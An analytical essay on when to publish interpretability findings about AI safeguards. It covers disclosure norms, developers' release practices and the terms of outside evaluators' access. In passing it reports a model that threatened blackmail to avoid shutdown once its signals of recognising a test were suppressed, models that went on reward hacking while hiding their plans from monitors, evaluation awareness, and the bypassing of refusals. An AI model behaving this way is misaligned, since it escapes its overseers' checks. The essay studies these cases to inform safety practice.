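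Attackers also have to be able to use the finding. A paper may contain everything they need, or they may need expertise and money as well. Sometimes they can use defensive knowledge against defenders, for instance by studying a detector's design to learn how to avoid it. The people who gain most have enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into that range depends partly on what a researcher releases. An insight mostly helps experts who had nearly discovered it themselves, while code helps people with less skill. Less skilled people could use the finding about refusals once toolmakers had automated the technique.

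A warning also helps defenders less if they already know about the problem, so it is worth more when it reveals one of many hidden weaknesses than when it describes the one obvious way to misuse a technology. Its value also depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Adoption is easy for a website, which its owner can fix for every visitor at once, and harder for a better lock, which each building's owner has to install.

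For a finding about a weak safeguard, most of the answers depend on who has the model's weights.

| Factor | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Only what they can learn by testing inputs | Quite possibly, with enough skill and hardware |
| Can they use it? | Only through the requests they send | Yes, they can alter the model itself |
| Can defenders act on it? | The developer can retrain the model or add checks | The developer can improve the next version, and whoever runs a copy can add checks |
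| How fast does a fix spread? | To every user at once | Slowly, and never to some copies |

Publishing a finding about a closed model tells attackers something they probably couldn't have discovered, but they can do little with it. Attackers can do much more with a finding about an open-weight model, but they are also more likely to have discovered it already.

### Why the software argument doesn't carry over

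Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reasonable case for publishing software flaws once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

Disclosure helps defenders less when they have no easy way to protect themselves. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone defend against them.

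Critics of OpenAI's decision applied the software argument to AI. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who published a replica of GPT-2, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with software security, where a delay of about a month is often enough. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to fix than software. They cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People will keep recognising each other by voice because it is useful. Automatic detection would only partly help, since attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and checking every call would be expensive and intrusive. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing in computer security.

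Their main reason doesn't fit interpretability very well, because a weak safeguard is a fault in the model rather than in society. The developer of a closed model can change the model for everyone, as the owner of a website can, but knowing whether the change worked is harder than making it.

Their advice that researchers judge a whole line of work instead of a single paper does apply here, since others may later remove the limitations that made a result look harmless.

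### Security without a secret design

Cryptographers have long distrusted secrecy. In the 19th century Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The owner then has only a small secret to protect, and can replace it if it leaks.

This is a rule for building systems, and safeguards in open-weight models fare badly under it. Anyone who downloads the weights has the entire design, and there is no secret key. If a safeguard fails as soon as someone understands it, it was already insecure on the day of release, and a paper that explains it only makes this obvious. A developer who accepts the rule wouldn't count a refusal mechanism as protection against people who have the weights, and would look for protections that still work when attackers understand them, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

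The rule is less helpful to a researcher who finds the weakness after the model's release. The insecure design is already on other people's computers, and issuing a new key won't fix it. Publishing would help later developers avoid the mistake, but it would also help people who want to misuse the current copies. Staying silent would delay those people until someone else finds the weakness. Since no repair will reach every copy in that time, the delay helps only if people move to a newer model or she warns those who run the old one.

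The developer of a closed model can publish how a type of monitor works but keep private which features it reads. The list of features is somewhat like a cryptographic key, because the developer can choose different ones if it leaks.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) tries to reconcile the programmers' slogan "no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". One variable in his model is how much an attacker learns from each attempt, as *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user sees that the attempt failed and can try another within seconds, so repeated attempts erode secrecy about that safeguard. A monitor that silently reports a conversation to the developer gives the user no such feedback, so secrecy about it should last longer.

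### Telling the developer first

Software researchers usually reduce the conflict through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes the *CERT Guide to CVD*, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, set a fixed deadline. Willis (2025) describes its policy at the time, which gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, gave users another 30 days to install the patch. Under an earlier version of the policy, according to Google Project Zero (2019), vendors had fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days or a short grace period, and the team had disclosed the other 60 without a patch.

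Google and Anthropic are shortening their disclosure deadlines. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for reports made from January 2027, vendors will have 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, down from 90. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google's Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

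The main reason for shorter deadlines is that AI tools have made it easier for several people to find the same flaw. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report the same bug at once, often on the same day. But in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that shorter deadlines may lead software maintainers to burn out and give up.

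These policies cover software flaws, and the reason for shortening their private periods applies to only some interpretability findings. A long private period is safest for findings about a closed model's internal components, which outsiders can't examine.

It can also be hard to know whom to tell. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only eight coordinate with other organisations. Someone who finds a flaw that affects many models may have to report it to each developer separately, using forms that require different information. Longpre and colleagues built a system that can send one report to several recipients. When a software flaw affects several maintainers, Anthropic's policy is to aim to notify all of them before the finding becomes public. For an open-weight model, this would mean notifying everyone who had adapted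 it or run a copy, and no developer has a complete list of those people.

### What counts as a fix for an internal mechanism?

A programmer can delete a faulty line of code and test the result, but the developer of a language model usually can't point to one faulty weight. The developer can retrain the model until it behaves properly on the examples in the report. However, further training often leaves the underlying ability in place, as O'Brien and colleagues note, so the model may still fail on similar examples.

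The developer can also put a separate filter in front of the model. This may protect a closed service well, even if the mechanism inside the model is unchanged, but people who run an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

A new version of a model sometimes makes part of a finding obsolete. Trott's results suggest that a map of exact locations within one model may not apply to a newly trained successor. A pattern that recurs across models is more likely to still apply.

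The best test of a fix would be to give the repaired model to the researcher who reported the problem. She could repeat her analysis, try variations, and check whether the finding still gave an attacker any advantage. If it didn't, the developer could reasonably call the problem fixed, even though the mechanism was still there. But she would need access to the model's internals again, and without it she would have to take the developer's word that the fix worked.

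An account of how refusals normally work may help attackers, but it gives the developer no error to correct by the deadline, so coordinated disclosure provides only advance notice. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give adversaries an advantage during the gap before it is fixed. Such gaps were rare among the software flaws Project Zero reported, but they would be normal for open-weight models, at least for copies that nobody updates.

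### The MLCommons release criteria

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar decision about test results. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, had measured how well the safeguards of eight open-weight models withstood attempts to bypass them. The paper recommends that release decisions consider how severe a weakness is, how readily it transfers and scales, how easily it can be patched, and what downstream consequences it could have.

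The same criteria can be used to sort interpretability findings. Transferability here means whether a weakness appears in other models, but Shevlane and Dafoe use the word for turning defensive knowledge into an attack.

| Criterion | How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin | How several open-weight chat models refuse requests |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how bad is the worst realistic use? | No harmful use is apparent | Serious |
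| Transferability: does it hold in other models? | Yes, at least in Gemma-2 2B | Yes |
| Scalability: can many people use it cheaply? | There is nothing to exploit | Yes, because software automates the technique |
| Patchability: can the developer repair every copy? | There is nothing to repair | No |

Both findings hold in more than one model, so transferability alone is a poor reason for secrecy. It matters that a finding transfers when the finding is also harmful and hard to patch.

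MLCommons treated each disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. It published its general methods and each model's overall grade, withheld the test materials, and let only authorised auditors and researchers inspect the full evidence, under controlled conditions.

How much to disclose can depend on whether defenders can act on the details, as well as on how severe the harm is. MLCommons gave equal scrutiny to results on weapons of mass harm and on child sexual exploitation, but it plans to publish them differently. For weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for individual models later, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

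MLCommons publishes sensitive results only if they are accurate enough to report with margins of error. Its automated scoring didn't yet meet that standard, so MLCommons withheld each model's results for individual types of harm. Interpretability researchers could adopt the same condition, since many of their findings explain only part of a model. A wrong claim that one company's safeguard is weak could harm the company without helping anyone fix anything.

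### Does interpretability favour defenders?

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-wrote the proposal for selective publishing, argued in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that much of the field helps defenders more than attackers. He used "defenders" to mean people working on alignment, and the danger he considered was faster progress in capabilities rather than misuse.

The idea comes from biosecurity. Researchers who make a virus more dangerous to study it certainly create a threat, but they may never find a vaccine. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses doesn't require anyone to create a deadlier one, and the vaccine may protect against strains that nobody has seen.

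Hobbhahn argued that interpretability, like a broad vaccine, helps defenders more than attackers. Researchers can use its tools on existing models, without first building a more powerful one, and can inspect a model during training, before deployment. A tool that exposes a dangerous model is useful immediately because the developer can turn the model off, whereas someone who wants to make a model more capable still has to design the improvement. Hobbhahn also thought that alignment needs a detailed understanding of models, while capabilities researchers can manage with trial and error.

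Hobbhahn thought the advantage of disclosure was clearest for general methods and might almost disappear for a very good understanding of one specific phenomenon. He was most concerned about findings that show people how to improve a model without explaining why the improvement works. His example was Neel Nanda's analysis of *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly learns the general rule. Hobbhahn thought the analysis might eventually advance capabilities but supported its publication. Nanda replied that this kind of work, on toy models, worried him least.

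His argument supports publishing methods more than publishing findings about safeguards. An account of how one model refuses requests is detailed knowledge of a specific phenomenon, the type that gives defenders the weakest advantage. The immediate benefit also depends on someone being able to act on the finding. A developer can turn off a closed service but not the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

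One commenter thought defenders could lose their advantage if a very capable AI had read about the tools, and wanted researchers to keep the tools off the internet. Under Kerckhoffs's rule, researchers would instead rely only on tools that still work when the AI knows about them.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds a weakness in a safeguard. If she shares it only with the developer and a few auditors, their work prevents 10 units of harm (the numbers here are invented). If she publishes it, outsiders help too, and the total rises to 14, a gain of 4.

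Attackers who can use the finding cause 20 units of harm. Publication is responsible for that harm only if the attackers didn't already have the finding and do have the access they need to use it:

cost of publication = 20 × chance they lacked the finding × chance they have access

| Case | Chance they lacked it | Chance they have access | Cost | Gain | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
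| Open weights | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Open weights, easy to rediscover | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | +2 |

Suppose publishing a finding has a benefit of 4, and does harm of 20 if attackers lacked the finding and have the access to use it. With open weights, attackers have that access, so publication does more good than harm only if the chance that they lacked the finding is below 0.2 (20 × 0.2 = 4). With closed weights and a 0.1 chance of access, the expected harm is at most 2, so publication does more good than harm even if no attacker would otherwise have found the weakness.

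The example favors publication by keeping the gain at 4 in every case, although fixes reach fewer copies of an open-weight model. If the gain fell to 1, publishing even the easily rediscovered finding would do net harm. The example also favors restricted sharing by assuming that no auditor leaks the finding.

The chance that an attacker has the model's weights and the chance that they don't already know about the weakness aren't independent. People who have the weights are more likely to have found the weakness already, so the relevant figure is the chance that attackers with access didn't know about it.

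Access is the easiest input to estimate. Nobody has measured the other inputs for a real interpretability finding. AuditBench measured how often an auditor found a planted behaviour, but it didn't measure how much harm a repair would prevent or how much more outsiders would contribute after publication.

Researchers could at least estimate how easily others would rediscover a finding by giving several independent teams the same open-weight model and counting how many reached the same result within a year. In the example, changing only the ease of rediscovery changes the result of publishing a finding about an open-weight model from a loss of 6 to a gain of 2.

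## What do developers and researchers publish and withhold now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their interpretability methods and selected findings about their commercial models, but they release trained tools mainly for models whose weights anyone can download. Developers have to decide what to release without good measurements of how much a finding would help attackers or defenders.

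### Anthropic's attribution graphs

By May 2024, Anthropic was describing features inside a commercial model, Claude Sonnet. TIME reported that the company's researchers had found millions of them, including one for unsafe code. Claude wrote code with an exploitable bug when they strengthened that feature and harmless code when they suppressed it.

The Claude 3.5 Haiku paper of March 2025 disclosed more. Lindsey and colleagues published a series of case studies and put the graphs online for readers to explore. Two of the studies were about safeguards in a model the public was using. One examined how Haiku comes to refuse harmful requests, and the other examined why a particular attempt to get around a refusal had worked. The second study carried more risk because any user could act on what it disclosed about inputs.

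Anthropic kept Haiku's weights and its dictionary of 30 million features private. The graphs of Haiku also don't show which layer a feature is in. Ameisen and colleagues had arranged features by layer when they demonstrated the method on an 18-layer research model. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues instead placed each feature according to the longest path connecting it to the input, and merged the error terms from all layers into one per word fragment. They note that the arrows still point upwards, and they don't mention secrecy.

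They may have found this layout easier to read. If Anthropic meant to conceal the number of layers, the reason was probably commercial. The number of layers is a design detail, like the model width that Carlini and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's services. It would interest a rival but be of almost no use to an attacker who doesn't have the weights.

The tracing software that Anthropic released two months later works on open-weight models. The company said that understanding of AI lagged far behind AI capabilities, and that it wanted to make language models easier for others to study. The software's graphs of Gemma relied on tools that Google DeepMind had trained and released. Neuronpedia later announced ready-made feature dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model, so other researchers did not have to train their own.

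### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that takes much less work to apply. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that a model's current activations make it more likely to say, now or later. They build it in three steps:

1. At one layer, they measure how a small change in the activations would alter the activations in the final layer, at the same word fragment and at later ones.
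2. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gives a square table of numbers for that layer.
3. They multiply any new activation from the layer by the table, then apply the model's usual last step, which gives every word fragment in its vocabulary a score.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the method with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through Claude's processing, the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

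Anthropic released code for the core methods and a demonstration on open-weight models. The lens needs no second network, so anyone with a model's weights can use the code to build a lens for that model. For open-weight models, publishing the method therefore comes close to publishing the lens itself. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

Releasing Claude's own lens would disclose more. The table for each layer has as many rows as the model's width, so anyone with the full set of tables could find the width and count the layers. A feature dictionary also reveals the width of the activations it was trained on, because each feature is a list of that many numbers. A developer that wants to hide its model's design therefore has a commercial reason to withhold these tools even when they are harmless.

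Anthropic has published some unflattering findings about Claude. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed patterns like these, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the original test may have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

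Gurnee and colleagues also published a training technique based on the lens. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. After this training, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those situations. Other developers can now try the technique, but if training caused the word "honest" to appear in the lens, seeing it is weaker evidence that the model is honest.

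Anthropic showed its paper on a global workspace in language models to selected outsiders before publishing it. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers in May and June, during which the report changed partly in response to their queries. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired much of the paper. They were well qualified to check how Anthropic had used the theory, though a critic of the theory might have asked different questions.

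Anthropic made similar choices with natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. It published findings about Claude, released the code and offered a demonstration on several open models.

### Findings in system cards

A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, usually at release. Anthropic devoted more than 20 pages of its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to interpretability. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders to investigate the model's behaviour. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on internal analyses that covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training and the features involved in destructive actions.

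These cards disclose findings about current models, including some that reflect badly on the developer's own tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one such finding from the Opus card. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals of recognising a test, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus might therefore cooperate with misuse more often in deployment than its tests suggested. It also offered the more reassuring explanation that the model may use the same signals to recognise attempts at misuse, and that these signals would still be present outside a test.

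The finding helps readers judge the safety tests and gives a would-be attacker very little.

The cards give less detail about the tools than about the results. According to an unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, the Mythos card places the sparse autoencoder at about two-thirds of the model's depth and names features such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Readers can learn from these labels which concepts the researchers found, but not how to detect them. Giving a fraction instead of a layer number also avoids disclosing how many layers the model has.

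### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, June 2024) is OpenAI's largest published study of a commercial model's features. It describes a dictionary of 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations. OpenAI released the training code, a website for viewing features, and dictionaries for open-source models, but not the GPT-4 dictionary. It also reported that passing GPT-4's activations through that dictionary reduced performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

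OpenAI has since published findings about a later product, GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues studied why the model began to misbehave in many situations after training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code. They found a feature associated with a "toxic persona" that helped control the effect. Later in 2025, another OpenAI team built small language models with most of their weights set to zero, which made their circuits easier to trace. Research models like these give outsiders something to study without revealing the design of a product.

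Google DeepMind has shared artefacts more freely than the other two. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 family. Anyone could already download the weights of these models, so the autoencoders saved researchers work without revealing the models' design.

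Google has been more selective about what it publishes on Gemini, its closed model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues explained how they designed probes to detect misuse and reported that earlier designs often failed on long inputs. Google used this work in versions of Gemini available to the public but kept the trained probes private.

Google DeepMind has also limited publication more generally. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company had tightened internal review and introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. The researchers attributed the change largely to competition. The report wasn't specifically about interpretability, and a month earlier the company's interpretability team had published disappointing results from its work with sparse autoencoders.

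| Release | Method | Finding | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs | Published | Selected case studies | Haiku's dictionary kept private |
| Tracing software | Code released | Examples from Gemma and Llama | For open-weight models |
| Jacobian lens | Code released | Selected readings from Claude | Demonstration on open-weight models |
| Claude system cards, 2026 | Described | Results of safety investigations | Some feature labels |
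| GPT-4 features | Code released | Sample features | Dictionaries for open-source models only |
| Gemma Scope | Published | Mostly tests of the tools | Full dictionaries for Gemma |
| Gemini probes | Published | Test results | Trained probes kept private |

None of these releases added an explanation to the answers that ordinary users receive. The closest thing many users get to an explanation of each answer is the reasoning trace, and developers have often withheld that too.

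### Hidden reasoning traces

When OpenAI introduced its o1 models in September 2024, it showed users a summary of each reasoning trace instead of the full text. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* gives three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for signs of misbehaviour.

The monitoring argument is that a trace is most informative when the model can write it freely. If customers read the raw trace, the developer has an incentive to train the model not to write anything embarrassing, and the model may also learn to leave out warning signs. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a version of this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* by penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning its plans.

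That result is a good reason not to train a model on how its traces look. It is a weaker reason to hide the traces, because a company could show customers the raw text without trying to make it look better.

The worry about copying has stronger evidence behind it. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected a Gemini model's answers and reasoning traces for 1,000 questions. They used these to train an open-weight model, which then beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. The open-weight model was already capable, so the traces didn't supply all of its ability. But a limit on queries would hardly have hindered them from collecting so few examples.

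Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning traces with summaries in May 2025. Some developers objected because they had used the full text to work out why their prompts failed. Anthropic showed raw traces when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, but for Claude 4, in May, it had a smaller model summarise the longer ones. It described the summaries as a way to prevent misuse, and invited customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. DeepSeek showed the full traces of its R1 model and released the weights in January 2025. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its traces, so hiding them is only practical for a closed service.

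Customers also objected that OpenAI charged them for hidden text they couldn't inspect. Hiding traces also hinders independent research. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers and checked whether the traces showed that the models had used them. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces showed this about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. An outsider can't repeat that test reliably with summaries, because a summary might leave out the part of the trace that mentions the hint.

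The same result weakens the users' case a little, since even a full trace may not give the real reason for an answer. But outsiders need the raw text to find out how often that happens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card has a section on ruling out hidden, encoded content in the model's reasoning, but readers who see only summaries can't check its conclusion.

The three reasons for withholding raw traces justify different restrictions. If the traces spoil the user experience, the developer can make them optional. Developers who want to monitor the traces can still show them to an outside evaluator, as long as nobody uses the evaluator's reactions to train the model. The risk of copying is a reason to keep the traces from competitors. Because so few examples may be enough for copying, a contract that forbids training on them is likely to work better than a limit on how many a researcher can see.

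### How researchers answer a conference checklist

Academic researchers make similar decisions, often while filling in a form. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". They can answer yes or no, or "not applicable" if the paper poses no such risks.

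Zhang and Wang (2026) chose "not applicable" in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They had tested hundreds of sparse autoencoders and released their code and the autoencoders they had trained. They explained that these were tools for small and medium-sized models with "no demonstrated dual-use risk". That is reasonable for their work, but it sets a low bar, because the finding about refusals also had no demonstrated record of misuse when it first came out.

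*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* also answers "not applicable", but gives a different explanation. Its researchers trained models with hidden faults, and stated that they had not released any with a high risk of misuse and would not do so. A simple count of "not applicable" answers would miss this decision to withhold.

The safeguards question also leaves out findings, since it asks only about data and models. A researcher who published only a detailed explanation of how to defeat a safeguard could truthfully answer "not applicable". A separate question on broader impacts does cover findings. It asks authors to discuss negative uses when there is a direct path to them, and suggests measures such as restricted release.

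Franco and colleagues discussed possible misuse of their circuit-tracing method in their broader impacts section. They also warned that people may trust the automatic descriptions of a model's signals too much, especially in safety or compliance work, and recommended that a person check the descriptions. Secrecy wouldn't reduce that risk, and it would leave fewer people to notice the mistakes.

The checklist also encourages disclosure. Every paper should give other researchers some way to reproduce or verify its results. For a closed model, the conference accepts that only certain people may have access, but others should still have some way to check the work. It doesn't normally reject papers for withholding code unless the code is central to the contribution. Researchers can therefore keep a risky tool private and still publish if they explain their evidence well enough.

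### Sharing between developers

Developers can also share a finding with each other without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in advanced AI.

A newly discovered weakness in a safeguard would fit the agreement well, especially if other companies' models might share it. It is less clear whether a general account of how refusals work would count, because that isn't a fault in any one model. Outsiders can't easily tell how often members share interpretability findings, because the arrangement is only useful if the details stay private. The Forum also doesn't include every developer of open-weight models. DeepSeek wasn't a member when the agreement was announced,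 so a warning shared only among members might not reach it.

Researchers at competing companies also share work informally. Lindsey and colleagues thanked 35 people for reviewing an early version of the Haiku paper, including Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Leo Gao of OpenAI. Anthropic evidently let some of its rivals' staff read the findings before publication, so commercial secrecy is an unlikely reason for withholding anything in that draft, though it could still explain anything Anthropic removed before sending it out.

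### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

OpenAI gave both competitive and safety reasons for hiding o1's traces, but developers often leave something out without explaining why. In those cases, considering who could use the missing material can suggest a reason. The number of layers in Claude would be more useful to rivals than to attackers, unlike the list of features that a misuse monitor reads. A feature dictionary is harder to classify because it reveals something about a model's design and could also help someone who had stolen the weights.

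Another clue to a developer's reason for withholding a finding is who may still see it, since fear of misuse is no reason to refuse a trusted evaluator. The timing of release is also a clue. If the finding reveals a fault, the safety reason for withholding it becomes much weaker once a repair works, unless other models have the same fault. A design secret stays valuable for as long as rivals could use it. A fixed delay, such as the six months reported at Google DeepMind, fits a commercial reason better than a safety one, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has repaired a fault.

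Developers may also withhold findings to protect their reputation and describe the decision as a safety measure. Anthropic published the blackmail result and the doubts about its Opus tests, but this is only limited evidence against that explanation, because readers can't see what a company withheld. A company that had two embarrassing findings and published both could have the same public record as one that had 12 and published two.

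A developer could make its publication record easier to judge by stating how many investigations it ran, how many it did not publish, and why. For example, it could say that it withheld a list of features because its misuse monitor reads them. This would give an attacker almost no useful information, and an outside evaluator who had seen the list could confirm the reason.

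## How do outside evaluators get access, and who decides what they may publish?

An outside evaluator can confirm a developer's reasons for withholding a finding only if the developer lets the evaluator see the finding. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to bring evaluators inside the company. Evaluators need access to discover something and the right to publish in order to share it, and a developer can grant either without the other.

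### From remote queries to a desk in the building

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane described how a developer can let people use an AI system through an interface the developer controls, instead of giving them a copy. Bucknall and Trager applied this idea to outside researchers in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) and asked what access those researchers' studies would need.

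In the simplest form of access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator queries it remotely and receives more than an ordinary customer would. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. The access OpenAI provided included the finished model, a second version labelled "railfree" and the raw reasoning traces (METR, 2026).

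A remote service could also answer questions about a model's internals. An evaluator might submit 500 prompts and ask how often the features for recognising a test were active. A count alone would reveal nothing about the model's design, whereas the length of the raw activations would reveal the model's width. With remote access, the developer can also see every query and could learn which tests the evaluator relies on.

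Evaluators can see more during a supervised visit, but they depend on what the developer has ready for them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, visited OpenAI after autonomous agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They flagged gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

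Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote the 2023 proposal for selective publishing. Apollo says testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before release, and the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

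Embedded access would also help with a problem specific to interpretability. If a developer reports that its probe found few signs of deception, readers need to know whether training rewarded the model for low readings on that probe. Embedded evaluators could check the training records, which should show this even if the finished model does not.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that in private negotiations as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

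Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

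However, a few months earlier, OpenAI had the right to approve at least one evaluator's text. METR published its June evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement and noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers might reasonably check a report for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's reputation, should have a say in whether it appears.

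The companies worry most that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, and barring whole organisations rather than individuals would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that arguments arise because information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. Careful wording sometimes solves this. For example, an evaluator can report that a developer searched a quarter of a model's layers for signs of deception without saying how many layers the model has. This doesn't work when the secret is itself the evidence, such as when a particular training method causes the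 problem.

What evaluators may publish also depends on how their contract defines confidential information. A contract that Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing such information without the company's consent. If the definition covers only design details, evaluators can still publish most of their conclusions, but if it covers everything they learn on the premises, the company in effect has a veto over publication.

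Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the letter also argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

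Anthropic's first named evaluator, Faculty, doesn't obviously meet that last condition. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access and tokens (free use of their models). METR also has other funding, and its *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. So METR could probably offend a developer without running short of money, but it couldn't replace the access if that developer stopped inviting it.

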